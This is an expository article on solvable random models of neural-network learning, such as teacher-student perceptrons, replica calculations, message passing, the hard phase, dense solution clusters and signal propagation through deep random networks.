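# Solvable random models of neural-network learning

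## What a solvable random model is

A solvable random model of learning is a simplified neural network that trains on artificial random data, set up so that a theorist can calculate its errors exactly when the network and the data set are very large. Physicists have worked with such models since the 1980s, at first using tools developed for disordered magnets. The data are artificial because an exact calculation needs a known probability distribution, and nobody can write one down for photographs or English sentences.

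A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Training uses a set of examples with known labels. The training error is the network's average mistake on those examples, and the test error is the average on fresh examples from the same source. Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, treats the test error as a central measure because it shows how well the network generalises. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the training error (or a smooth stand-in for it, the loss), moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. This procedure doesn't use the test examples, so a low test error needs an explanation.

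### The recipe

A theorist begins with three choices, which Cui lists as a data distribution, a target function that supplies the labels, and a model together with its training procedure. The target function is very often a neural network with fixed random weights, called the teacher. The student is the network that trains on the teacher's labels. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) explains this arrangement by pointing out that a teacher puts structure into otherwise random data, and that its number of free weights sets the least information a student must extract to reconstruct the teacher.

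One example is a single neuron. Each input x is a list of d independent numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the teacher is a random list of d weights, w\*. The label is +1 if the weighted sum w\*·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. The student has its own weights, w, and receives n labelled examples. Its learning rule might be gradient descent or an ideal procedure such as Bayes-optimal prediction, which is the best possible for someone who knows how the data were generated but not the teacher's weights.

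The student has d weights, but its test error depends only on the angle θ between its weight vector w and the teacher's weight vector w\*. Each neuron splits the input space in two along a boundary perpendicular to its weight vector, and the two neurons give different outputs on exactly the inputs that fall between the boundaries. Gaussian inputs point in all directions equally often, so the test error is θ/π, which is one half when the vectors are at right angles, one third at 60 degrees, and zero when they point in the same direction. For a teacher of fixed length, the angle follows from two numbers, the overlap w·w\*/d between student and teacher and the student's squared length w·w/d. Physicists call such summary numbers order parameters.

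To find the values of the order parameters, the theorist takes the high-dimensional limit, in which n and d go to infinity while the sample ratio α = n/d stays fixed. With far fewer examples than weights, the student remains nearly at right angles to the teacher, and with far more, it nearly coincides with the teacher, so the interesting part of the learning curve lies at finite α. In this limit the order parameters obey equations that contain no individual weights. For a student that has finished training, physicists often derive these equations with the replica method, a calculation from the physics of disordered magnets. For a student still in training, Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, distinguish two situations. If the student uses each example only once, a set of differential equations describes its progress. Repeated passes over the same examples require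 a much more complicated set, because the weights then already depend on those examples.

The same steps apply to networks with hidden units, but at other scalings. With a fixed number of hidden units, a small table of overlaps replaces the single overlap. With infinitely many, the network can reduce to kernel regression, which uses a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. When the number of hidden units grows in proportion to d, the number of weights grows like d², so the natural sample ratio becomes n/d².

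### Why one large sample behaves like the average

The data and the teacher are random, but the theorist draws them once and holds them fixed while the student learns. Physicists call this quenched disorder. The term comes from spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the forces between pairs of atoms have random signs. Castellani and Cavagna, in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, call the disorder quenched when the forces stay constant on the time scale over which the atoms' magnetic directions, or spins, fluctuate. In a learning problem, the examples correspond to the forces and the student's weights to the spins.

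The data in these models are drawn at random and then held fixed, but different draws usually give nearly the same learning curve when the system is large. Coin tosses show why. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about five percentage points; in a million tosses, it differs by about a twentieth of one point. A single long run therefore gives nearly the same share as the average over all runs, and a quantity with this property is called self-averaging. Castellani and Cavagna apply the same argument to magnets by dividing a large one into many blocks, each still large. The magnet's free energy, an energy-like quantity, is the sum of the blocks' contributions plus a correction from the surfaces between them, which becomes negligible in a large sample. Because the blocks are independent, the sum behaves like a count of heads, and the variance of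 the free energy per spin falls as 1/N for N spins.

This argument works for finite-dimensional magnets with short-range forces. It does not apply to most learning models, where every weight interacts with every other and there is no surface to neglect. In *The Thermodynamic Limit in Mean Field Spin Glass Models*, Guerra and Toninelli proved that, for a large class of magnets with all-to-all interactions, the limit exists and individual samples converge to it with probability one.

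Some quantities never settle down in this way. Suppose a gambler's stake doubles on heads and halves on tails. After 100 tosses, a few extremely lucky runs raise the average stake to about five billion times the original, while the median gambler has exactly the original stake. The logarithm of the stake, divided by the number of tosses, is close to zero for nearly everyone. Learning problems have the same difficulty. Physicists add up a weight for every possible student to get a sum called the partition function. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that this sum fluctuates exponentially with the size of the system, whereas its logarithm tends to be self-averaging. The logarithm is much harder to average than the sum, which is why the replica method exists. An average can also mislead when outcomes fall into two groups. If half of all training runs found the teacher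 and half learned nothing, the mean error would not match the error of any run.

### Phase transitions

The large-size limit also produces sharp thresholds. The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom has a spin that points up or down, and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, shows that all arrangements of the spins are equally likely at very high temperature, while only those with the least energy have a significant probability at very low temperature. In two or more dimensions, there is a critical temperature between these extremes, below which most spins line up.

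For a finite number of spins, every average changes smoothly with temperature because it comes from a finite sum of smooth functions. A true jump or kink can appear only in an infinite system. Real materials are finite, but they can change so steeply that the change is a discontinuity for practical purposes. Hohm gives the example of a bucket of water freezing, with roughly 10²⁵ molecules.

In learning, the amount of data often takes the place of temperature. Zdeborová's *Insights from exactly solvable high-dimensional models* describes several types of transition that appear as the amount of data grows. It links the discontinuous ones to a hard phase, a range of sample ratios in which there is enough data to find the teacher but no known efficient algorithm of the relevant kind finds it. Simulations use far fewer than 10²⁵ weights, so a jump in the equations appears as a steep slope in a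 simulated learning curve.

### Typical case and worst case

Classical learning theorists look for a guarantee that holds whatever rule produced the labels. They often use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a type of network can fit labels chosen by coin flips. For a network with two possible outputs, it ranges from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect fit to any labels). By a standard theorem, with high probability, the test error exceeds the training error by at most this number plus a term that vanishes for large data sets.

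Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, compared that guarantee with the exact error of a student that learns from a teacher's labels. A single neuron can fit coin-flip labels perfectly up to α = 2, where α is the number of examples per weight. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner rederived this capacity with replicas. Below it the complexity is 1, so the bound allows any test error, although a student with a teacher beats chance throughout that range. The gap is wider for a committee machine, a network whose K hidden units vote on the label. With plenty of data, its actual error falls in proportion to K/α, so doubling the data halves the error. The bound falls only as the square root of K√(log K)/α, so the same doubling lowers it by less than a third.

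The two approaches can also give curves of different shapes. Cui recalls that the worst-case bounds described a smooth improvement with more examples, while the physicists' calculations found abrupt transitions to perfect generalisation.

A worst-case bound, however, has the advantage of covering every labelling rule, while a typical-case result covers only the distribution of inputs and teachers that the theorist chose. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) presents general bounds and exact errors for toy data as complementary. The exact errors are the better starting point for explaining why trained networks do as well as they do, but only if the toy data resemble real data in the respects that matter.

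### Lazy training and feature learning

A network with hidden layers first converts its input into an internal representation, then computes its output from that representation. Training may or may not change the representation, and the mathematics differs greatly between the two cases. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment that Chizat and co-workers devised. A student network with 200 hidden units learns to match a teacher network with three, on two-dimensional inputs. The two runs differ only in a constant that multiplies the student's output. When the constant is 0.1, the student's weights must grow a good deal to match the teacher, and they gather along the teacher's directions. When it is 30, tiny changes to the weights are enough to reduce the loss.

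The run with the small multiplier shows feature learning, in which the hidden representation adapts to the task. The other run is in the lazy regime, where the representation barely changes and the student only recombines the features its random initial weights provide. In *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist*, Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala (2026) explain that lazy learning takes place only in the output layer, while feature learning takes place in all layers. Lazy networks are much easier to solve because their output depends linearly on the weights, so training becomes a form of regression. However, Simon and colleagues note that estimates based on lazy networks are often too high for the number of examples a real network needs.

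### From Hopfield to the present

Physicists' interest in neural networks grew out of an analogy with magnets, which Sompolinsky (1988) traces to a 1974 paper by William Little. The modern field begins with the model of memory in Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). The model connects N on-off neurons and stores patterns in the connections. For each stored pattern, the strength of the connection between two neurons increases by a fixed amount if they are in the same state and decreases by that amount if they are not. When the network starts from a damaged pattern, its neurons update one at a time, and each change lowers an energy of the same form as a magnet's until the network comes to rest, ideally at the intact pattern. Hopfield used random patterns, partly to imitate efficiently coded information and partly as "representing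 our ignorance". The network can store about 0.15N patterns before recall breaks down. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later mapped the model's phases with the replica method.

In 1988 Gardner asked how many random patterns a network could store with the best possible connections. Mézard (1989) rederived her result without replicas in *The space of interactions in neural networks*. Random patterns follow no rule that a network could discover, however, and much of the later work studied teachers and students. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) treated both rules that the student can reproduce exactly and rules that it cannot. According to Gabrié and colleagues, physicists in the 1980s and 1990s obtained results that could not be proved rigorously at the time. Mathematicians proved some of them much later.

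The success of deep learning revived the subject. Large networks with more weights than training examples generalised well, and worst-case theory often failed to explain why. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give this mismatch as a motive for seeking new methods. Theorists have since solved simplified versions of attention, the central component of today's language models, and of networks that remove noise from images. In 2024 Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton. Simon and colleagues count solvable models among five lines of evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, but concede that each nonlinear model captures only part of the learning process and that no common framework yet joins them.

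### Three kinds of check

Hopfield argued by analogy with sound that crude models might be informative. Sound waves require collisions between molecules, but any reasonable force between the molecules will produce suitable collisions, so the details of the force hardly matter. Physicists hope that learning is similarly insensitive to detail, and researchers test this hope in three ways.

The simplest check is a simulation, in which the researcher draws random data, trains a student of moderate size and compares its error with the formula. Hopfield's paper compares a calculation with a simulation for 100 neurons and ten stored patterns. The calculation, which estimated the noise that the patterns cause one another, gave a probability of about 0.40 that a pattern would survive without error, and the simulation gave 0.6. Later calculations often match simulations far more closely. But even a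 close match shows only that the calculation is right. The formula and the simulation both assume random data and the same simplified student, so their agreement is no evidence about photographs or practical networks.

A more informative check is to give the simplified student real inputs. The researcher measures, say, the average of a set of images and the correlations between their pixels, uses the formula to predict the student's error from these, and compares the prediction with the student's actual error on the images. If the two agree, the random inputs were an adequate substitute for real ones for that student and task. Many such agreements are due to Gaussian equivalence, which means that the errors are the same as for Gaussian data with the same mean and correlations. The student may still be quite unlike the networks engineers use.

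The hardest check is to train a full network on real data, with every layer free to change, and look for the effect that the model predicts. Exact agreement is rarely possible because real data have no teacher whose weights can be compared with the student's. Researchers look instead for a threshold, the slope of a learning curve, or the order in which a network learns parts of a task. Even a good match can have a different cause in the real network. Huang and Deng note that early work likened the loss of a deep network to the energy of a spin glass and suggested that bad local minima are rare, but that the assumptions behind the analogy remain unverified for practical architectures. The more convincing experiments change the supposed cause, such as the amount of data or the multiplier on the output, and test whether the effect shifts as the equations predict.

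## A single neuron learning from a teacher

The single neuron in the first example of a solvable model is called the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s. It outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its d inputs, which are again independent Gaussian numbers. If the weights are continuous, only their direction matters, so theorists fix the length of the weight vector at √d. The weights can also be binary, each either +1 or −1. Whether the weights are continuous or binary determines whether learning is gradual or sudden.

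### Storing random labels

Physicists first asked how much a perceptron can memorise. If each label is chosen by a coin toss, the only question is whether any set of weights reproduces the labels.

Gardner's idea was to measure the whole set of weights that fit, without following any particular learning procedure. Each example rules out the half of weight space that gives the wrong label, so the weights that fit everything form the intersection of n random half-spaces. In the notation of Gabrié and colleagues, with d for the number of weights, the size of this intersection is

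Z = ∫ dP(w) ∏ Θ(y w·x/√d).

Here P is uniform over the allowed weights, the product runs over the n examples (x, y), and Θ equals 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. A single mistake makes the product zero, so Z is the fraction of allowed weight vectors that fit every label. Z is the partition function, and physicists call the average of log Z, divided by d, the entropy.

For continuous weights, the entropy falls to minus infinity at the capacity, α = 2. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, recall that Thomas Cover had found the same number in 1965 by counting. The n planes that separate right from wrong answers cut weight space into regions, one for each set of labels that a perceptron can produce. When n = 2d, a perceptron can produce exactly half of all possible sets of labels. For large d, this share drops from nearly all to nearly none as n passes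 2d.

Binary weights have a lower capacity, about 0.833. Estimating it from the average number of solutions gives 1 instead, because there are 2ᵈ candidates and each fits n coin-toss labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the average is 2ᵈ⁻ⁿ. When n/d is between 0.833 and 1, a typical data set has no solution, but a few rare data sets have so many that the average stays high. Averaging the logarithm of the number of solutions avoids this distortion, and in 1989 Krauth and Mézard used replicas to find where typical data sets stop having solutions.

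Mathematicians took 37 years to confirm this value. Ding and Sun proved that the capacity is at least this large, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) proved the matching upper bound, but both proofs assumed that certain explicit functions stay below zero. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified these assumptions by computer, using arithmetic that tracks a guaranteed error bound through every operation. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

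### A teacher supplies the labels

Now let a second perceptron with random weights w\* label the inputs. At least one solution always exists, namely the teacher, so the question becomes how close the student gets to it. If R is the overlap of the two weight vectors after scaling both to the same length, the angle between them is arccos(R), and the test error θ/π from the earlier example becomes

ε = arccos(R)/π.

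An overlap of R = 0.9 means an angle of about 26 degrees and a test error of about 14%. The last few hundredths of overlap matter a lot because the angle shrinks only like the square root of 1 − R. The error is still 4.5% at R = 0.99, and an error of 1% requires R ≈ 0.9995.

Since the labels contain no noise, the teacher must be one of the allowed weight vectors that fit them, and each of these is equally likely. A student can pick one of them at random, but the Bayes-optimal prediction for each new input is the label that most of them give.

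The error rates of a random student and of the vote both depend on a single number q, the overlap w¹·w²/d between two fitting students picked independently. The teacher is statistically just another fitting vector, so a random student's overlap with it is also q. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) note in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that the vote gives the same answers as one perceptron whose weights are the average of all the fitting vectors. Averaging cancels the parts on which the students disagree, which shortens the vector and raises its cosine with the teacher from q to √q. If q = 0.81, a random student errs on 20% of new inputs and the vote on 14%.

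### The replica calculation

To find q for a given α, we start from the same Z as before, now with the teacher's labels, and compute the average of log Z over the random inputs and the random teacher.

The logarithm is the obstacle, and the replica method gets around it with copies. When m is close to zero, Zᵐ is approximately 1 + m log Z, which gives the identity

average of log Z = limit, as m → 0, of (1/m) log(average of Zᵐ).

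For a whole number m, the right-hand side is manageable. Zᵐ is the product of m identical integrals, so it measures groups of m students, called replicas, that all fit the same examples. The n examples are independent, so each group contributes pⁿ to the average, where p is the probability that all m students agree with the teacher on one random input.

The next step removes the individual weights. On a Gaussian input, the weighted sums of the m students and the teacher are themselves jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps between the weight vectors. The probability p therefore depends only on the table of overlaps, Q. With one student, for example, p is simply 1 − arccos(R)/π. The weights still determine how common each table is among groups of students, but that share has the form exp(d·s(Q)) for some function s. Putting the two together gives

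average of Zᵐ = ∫ dQ exp{d [s(Q) + α log p(Q)]}.

The two terms compete. Very few students lie close to the teacher, so s is small there, but those few are the most likely to fit the data. As α grows, the second term matters more and the balance moves towards the teacher.

The table still has m(m+1)/2 unknown entries. Because replicas are interchangeable, it is natural to assume that every pair of students has the same overlap and that every student has the same overlap with the teacher. This replica-symmetric assumption can fail. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) describes how it failed for a spin glass at low temperature, where Giorgio Parisi had to replace the single overlap with a function. In Bayes-optimal learning the assumption is correct, because the teacher is also interchangeable with the students.

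The exponent contains a factor of d, so in a large system the best table far outweighs all others. If two tables differ by just 0.01 inside the square brackets and d is 1,000, one contributes about 22,000 times as much as the other. The saddle-point method therefore replaces the integral with equations for the table that makes the exponent stationary.

Under the symmetric assumption, m appears in the formula as an ordinary number, and the theorist lets it go to zero. This step is the least secure, because the derivation was valid only for a positive whole number of copies and does not guarantee that the formula also holds for m between 0 and 1. The calculation also takes d to infinity before m goes to zero, although the limits in the identity are in the opposite order.

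What comes out is short. In the form that Barbier and colleagues use, the average of log Z per weight is the maximum over q, and the minimum over a second number r, of

ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − rq/2.

The problem with d weights and n examples splits into two problems, one for each function, and each has a single unknown. ψ comes from estimating one weight from a noisy measurement of strength r, and Ψ comes from predicting one label when the teacher's weighted sum is partly known, where q sets how well it is known.

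### Why binary weights produce a jump

The best achievable error falls smoothly as examples accumulate if the weights are continuous, even if many of them are exactly zero. If the weights are binary, the error falls smoothly until α ≈ 1.249, then drops abruptly to zero.

The jump occurs because the examples can eliminate every binary vector except the teacher. Below α = 1.249, exponentially many binary vectors fit the labels, and nearly all are far from the teacher. Each new example eliminates some of them. At α = 1.249 the last of these distant vectors are eliminated, and only the teacher remains. In the formula, the teacher corresponds to q = 1 and contributes −log 2 per weight, since it is one vector out of 2ᵈ. The distant vectors correspond to a smaller q, and their contribution falls as α grows, crossing −log 2 at α = 1.249.

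Any method needs at least one example per weight, because the teacher has d bits of unknown information and each label provides at most one. With unlimited computing time, the binary perceptron needs only about 25% more examples than this minimum.

### Approximate message passing

Checking all 2ᵈ candidates is infeasible even for d = 100. The main practical alternative in this model is approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and the uncertainty of that estimate.

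In each round, the algorithm uses its current estimates of the weights to predict the weighted sum for every training example. It then compares each prediction with the label to compute a correction, which is large when a confident prediction is wrong. It multiplies each correction by that example's inputs and adds up the results, which gives a noisy estimate of each weight. Finally, it combines this estimate with prior information about the weights. If the weights are binary, this step maps the estimate into the range from −1 to +1.

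The algorithm also subtracts a term from every prediction to avoid double counting. Each example's correction changes the weights, which are then used to predict the same example again. Without the subtraction, the effect of that correction would be counted as new evidence.

With the echo gone, the noisy reading of a weight behaves like the true value plus independent Gaussian noise. Theorists can therefore predict the algorithm's progress without running it, by means of a recursion called state evolution. If q is the overlap with the teacher after one round, the next round gives

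r = 2αΨ′(q), followed by a new overlap of 2ψ′(r).

With one example per binary weight and q = 0 at the start, the first round gives r = 2/π and an overlap of about 0.41. The test error falls from 50% to about 28% in that round.

The recursion uses the same two functions as the replica formula, and its fixed points are exactly the formula's stationary points. Starting from q = 0, message passing increases q until it reaches the formula's first local maximum. Below α ≈ 1.249, this is also the global maximum, so message passing predicts as well as any method could. Between about 1.249 and 1.493, the maximum at q = 1 is higher, but message passing stops at the lower one before reaching it. Above 1.493, the lower maximum no longer exists, and message passing reaches q = 1, where it recovers the teacher.

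The interval between the two thresholds is the hard phase. With 1,000 binary weights, it runs from roughly 1,249 to 1,493 examples. Earlier physicists had found the ratio of 1.493 examples per weight in their equations but, as Barbier and colleagues point out, had not connected it with any algorithm. Others had speculated that sampling methods would fail up to a ratio of about 1.628.

### How standard software compares

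Barbier and colleagues also tested general-purpose software on the same artificial data. For a perceptron with sparse continuous weights, logistic regression with a carefully tuned penalty came very close to the optimal error. For binary weights, it did not reach perfect generalisation anywhere near 1.493. Logistic regression fits continuous weights, so it cannot use the fact that each weight is +1 or −1, and the whole advantage in this problem comes from that fact.

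A harder test used the symmetric door rule, which gives the label +1 if the teacher's weighted sum is large in either direction and −1 if it is close to zero. With the boundary set so that both labels are equally common, perfect generalisation becomes possible at α = 1, the absolute minimum, but message passing achieves it only above about 1.566. The rule treats w\* and −w\* alike, so an uninformed student has no initial information about which way to move, and up to α ≈ 1.36 a guess with zero overlap with the teacher stays at zero.

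A network with two hidden units could represent this rule, one unit for each boundary. The researchers trained a larger network, with two hidden layers, in Keras. It learned the rule only approximately, and needed far more examples and iterations than message passing did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since message passing was given the form of the rule at the start. Still, it shows how many more examples a standard network uses than the task requires, which ordinary benchmarks cannot measure.

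### What is proved and what is conjecture

Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula for the single neuron. They built a chain of intermediate problems from the perceptron to the two one-variable problems and showed that log Z changes along it by exactly the predicted amount. The proof covers any inputs with independent entries of mean zero, unit variance and bounded third moment, not just Gaussian ones. Other mathematicians had already proved state evolution, so the failure of message passing in the hard phase is also a theorem, although the values 1.249 and 1.493 come from numerical evaluation without rigorous error bounds. Theorists have since extended Bayes-optimal calculations to networks with many hidden units.

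It is only a conjecture that every efficient algorithm must fail between 1.249 and 1.493. Barbier and colleagues knew of no method that does better and were inclined to think that none exists, but the same expectation proved wrong for some similar problems.

In phase retrieval, the student is given the size of each weighted sum but not its sign. For dense Gaussian weights and noiseless data, one measurement per weight suffices in principle, and message passing needs about 1.128. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) shows that an algebraic method can do better than message passing, which many researchers had thought no efficient algorithm could do. The method, known as LLL after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, searches for unusually short whole-number combinations of given vectors, and it recovers the weights from the smallest possible number of measurements.

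The gap can be much larger. *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021) considers a sparse vector with N entries hidden in a random subspace. Its analysis suggested that efficient recovery requires the subspace's dimension times the fraction of nonzero entries to be well below √N. If the vector has 10,000 entries and a tenth are nonzero, the dimension would have to be well below 1,000. But if the nonzero entries are each +1 or −1, LLL succeeds at any dimension up to 9,999.

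These methods depend on exact data. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) compares LLL with Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations. Gaussian elimination finds a hidden parity rule quickly but fails once a few labels are wrong. LLL also fails when there is a small amount of noise, and the noisy version of one problem it solves is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

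Researchers have made their conjectures more cautious in response. They often argue that a problem is hard by showing that no low-degree polynomial of the data solves it, and *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) describes a degree of about log n as the usual benchmark for efficient computation. *Optimal Spectral Recovery* explains that such polynomials are conjectured to match the best efficient algorithms only when each input has a constant amount of noise. The binary perceptron has noiseless labels, so this conjecture does not cover it. However, each label gives an inequality rather than an equation, so LLL lacks the precise numbers it exploits. This makes the hard phase plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for a noisy problem.

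### Isolated solutions and dense clusters

When weights are binary, the distance between two weight vectors can be measured by the number of weights in which they differ. Krauth and Mézard's calculation suggested that the weight vectors that fit a set of random labels are far apart, and later physicists concluded that a typical solution has no others nearby. An algorithm that improves its weights step by step should then have almost no chance of finding a solution, which raises the question of why training works at all.

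In October 2026, Gong and Li proved that typical solutions are isolated at every positive α. All but a vanishing fraction have no other solution within δd sign changes, for some constant δ that depends on α. This happens because every example involves every weight. Changing the signs of k of the d weights shifts each weighted sum by about √k, compared with a typical size of √d, so each label flips with probability about √(k/d). A neighbour at distance k is also a solution only if all αd labels stay the same, which has probability roughly exp(−c√(kd)) for some constant c. When k is a small enough fraction of d, this probability is so small that, even counting all possible neighbours, another solution is unlikely.

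Yet efficient algorithms do find solutions. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) notes that an early algorithm by Kim and Roche refuted the physicists' expectation that the search would be infeasible for every positive α.

Baldassi and co-workers explained this in 2015 by proposing that algorithms find atypical solutions. Their calculation scores each solution w by its local entropy, which is 1/d times the logarithm of the number of other solutions at a chosen distance from w. It then counts solutions with a weight that grows exponentially with this score, so that solutions with many neighbours dominate. This reveals dense clusters, each containing exponentially many solutions, in addition to the isolated ones. The clusters are so rare that a solution picked at random would almost never belong to one, and an ordinary replica calculation misses them for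 the same reason. But they are wide enough for an algorithm that moves in small steps to find.

This account now has rigorous support. Abbe, Li and Sly proved that at small α a connected cluster stretches almost across the whole space, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. Gong and Li combined their theorem with an earlier result to show that, for Gaussian inputs, any stable algorithm that reliably succeeds must return an atypical solution. An algorithm is stable if a slight change in the data changes its output only slightly.

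As α grows, the clusters break apart. Zecchina and Perrupato estimate that this happens at about α = 0.77 for random labels, and they conjecture that learning becomes hard beyond that threshold. *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (Zhang and Li, 2026) surveys the values of α that actual algorithms can reach, which the following table compares with the threshold.

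| Examples per binary weight | What happens with random labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.327 | Algorithms that fix the weights one by one, without revision, succeed at least this far | Proof |
| 0.60 | Repeated linear programming succeeds | Numerical evaluation of an exact recursion |
| 0.74 | Message-passing heuristics reach their approximate limit | Experiments |
| 0.77 | The dense clusters break apart | Replica calculation |
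| 0.833 | The last solutions disappear | Proof |

The entry at 0.60 is Zhang and Li's own result, from November 2026. Their algorithm lets each weight take any value between −1 and +1. It moves the weights in a random direction as far as the examples permit, then freezes every weight that has reached −1 or +1. It repeats this with the remaining weights and rounds the last few by a random walk.

The break-up of the clusters is closely related to the overlap gap property. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which, for some range of overlaps, no group of m solutions has all its pairwise overlaps within that range. A stable algorithm cannot cross such a gap, and mathematicians have used this to prove that a large class of methods fails. The proofs do not extend to all algorithms. Zhang and Li point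 out that linear programming is not stable, because its answer can jump when the data change slightly. Gaussian elimination solves systems of parity equations even though their solutions are just as disconnected.

Benedetti and colleagues used the gap to design a perceptron that should be very hard to train. Its output alternates between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum increases, like a square wave. Increasing the wave's frequency extends the gap down to arbitrarily small α, and the number of examples that message passing needs to find a teacher grows without limit. They suggest using the model in cryptography, which needs functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert.

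When a teacher supplies the labels, the clusters break apart at about α = 1.1, and the teacher becomes the only solution at α = 1.249. Between these values, message passing still predicts new labels as well as possible, because its averaged weights need not be binary. Finding one binary vector that fits every example is a different task, and it is hard throughout this range if Zecchina and Perrupato's conjecture is true.

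Dense clusters may also help explain why larger networks are easier to train. Zecchina and Perrupato describe a student that passes its input through a fixed layer of random units and learns only binary output weights. For a fixed amount of data, adding units first makes solutions possible, but these are isolated or sit in separate clusters, and none of the algorithms tested could fit the data. With still more units, the clusters merge. In experiments that varied the number of units, the algorithms began to succeed roughly where the calculation predicts this merging, though the experiments used only artificial data.

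In practical networks, whose weights are continuous, the nearest equivalent of a dense cluster is a flat minimum, a region where the training error stays low when the weights change a little. Baldassi and co-workers calculated that solutions in dense clusters generalise better than isolated ones, and Gabrié and colleagues report that flatter minima also tend to have lower test error in deep networks. Engineers have built training methods designed to find flat regions. However, the link between flatness and test error in deep networks is a correlation, and no one has yet calculated the local entropy of a full deep network trained on real data.

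## Deep networks with random weights: signal propagation and loss surfaces

In the perceptron calculations, the data and the teacher were random. Physicists have also treated the deep network itself as random, in two different ways. The theory of signal propagation describes a network before training, when its weights are in fact random, and predicts how far an input signal can travel through the layers. The spin-glass model replaces the loss surface that training descends with a random one. Experiments confirmed the theory of signal propagation in some detail, but the spin-glass model rests on assumptions that real networks violate.

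### From one layer to the next

Each unit in a deep network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result h through an activation function φ. Suppose every layer has N units, each weight is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias from one with variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps the sums at a similar size however wide the network is.

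Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed an input through such a network. Let q be the average of h² over the units in one layer. In the next layer, each h is a sum of many independent terms, so it is Gaussian, and its variance is σ_w² times the average squared output of the layer before, plus σ_b². In a wide network that average is almost exactly its expected value, which gives

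new q = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard Gaussian number and E is the average over it. For tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and +1, q settles at a fixed value q\*, often within four layers. Simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer closely followed the formula.

A network must also keep different inputs apart. If a slight change to the input shifts the sums in one layer by small amounts δ, the outputs shift by φ′(h)δ, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The next layer multiplies these shifts by its random weights, and the biases cancel because they are the same for both inputs. On average, the squared difference between the two inputs is therefore multiplied in every layer by

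χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q\* z)²].

χ is easy to calculate for the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 for about half the units and 0 for the rest, so χ = σ_w²/2, where σ_w² is the weight variance times the layer width. With zero biases, each layer also multiplies q by χ, so σ_w² = 2 preserves both the signal and small differences within it. In a layer of 1,000 units, this means a weight variance of 0.002.

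Small errors in σ_w² compound quickly with depth. If σ_w² is 1.8, then χ = 0.9, and only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of the squared signal remains after 100 layers. If σ_w² is 2.2, the squared signal grows almost 14,000-fold over the same depth.

### Order and chaos

For tanh networks, the line χ = 1 divides the plane of weight and bias variances into two phases. In the ordered phase, where χ is below 1, any two inputs become more alike from layer to layer until the network gives practically the same output for both. In the chaotic phase, where χ is above 1, even nearly identical inputs drift apart. Poole and colleagues illustrated this by sending a circle of inputs through random networks. With large weights, the circle became a tangled curve whose curvature grew exponentially with depth.

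Chaotic networks can therefore compute very complicated functions, but they are not easy to train. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that the gradients used in training follow the same rule in reverse, with each layer multiplying the squared gradient by χ on the way back from the output. The early layers receive almost no gradient in the ordered phase and an enormous one in the chaotic phase, problems engineers had long known as vanishing and exploding gradients. The derivation falsely assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, but its predictions agreed well with gradients measured in 240-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

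The theory also gives the depth over which information survives. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every ξ = −1/ln χ layers. For χ = 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers. In the chaotic phase, the correlation between two inputs settles at a value below 1, and a similar formula gives the depth over which it approaches that value. At the boundary between the phases, ξ is infinite.

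### Tests on trained networks

Schoenholz and colleagues predicted that a network can be trained only if its depth is not much greater than ξ. They trained networks with 10 to 300 layers and a range of weight variances on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training succeeded up to a depth of about 6ξ, which is 57 layers when χ = 0.9. The theory does not explain the factor of six. The limit did not obviously depend on the data set, the training time or the optimiser.

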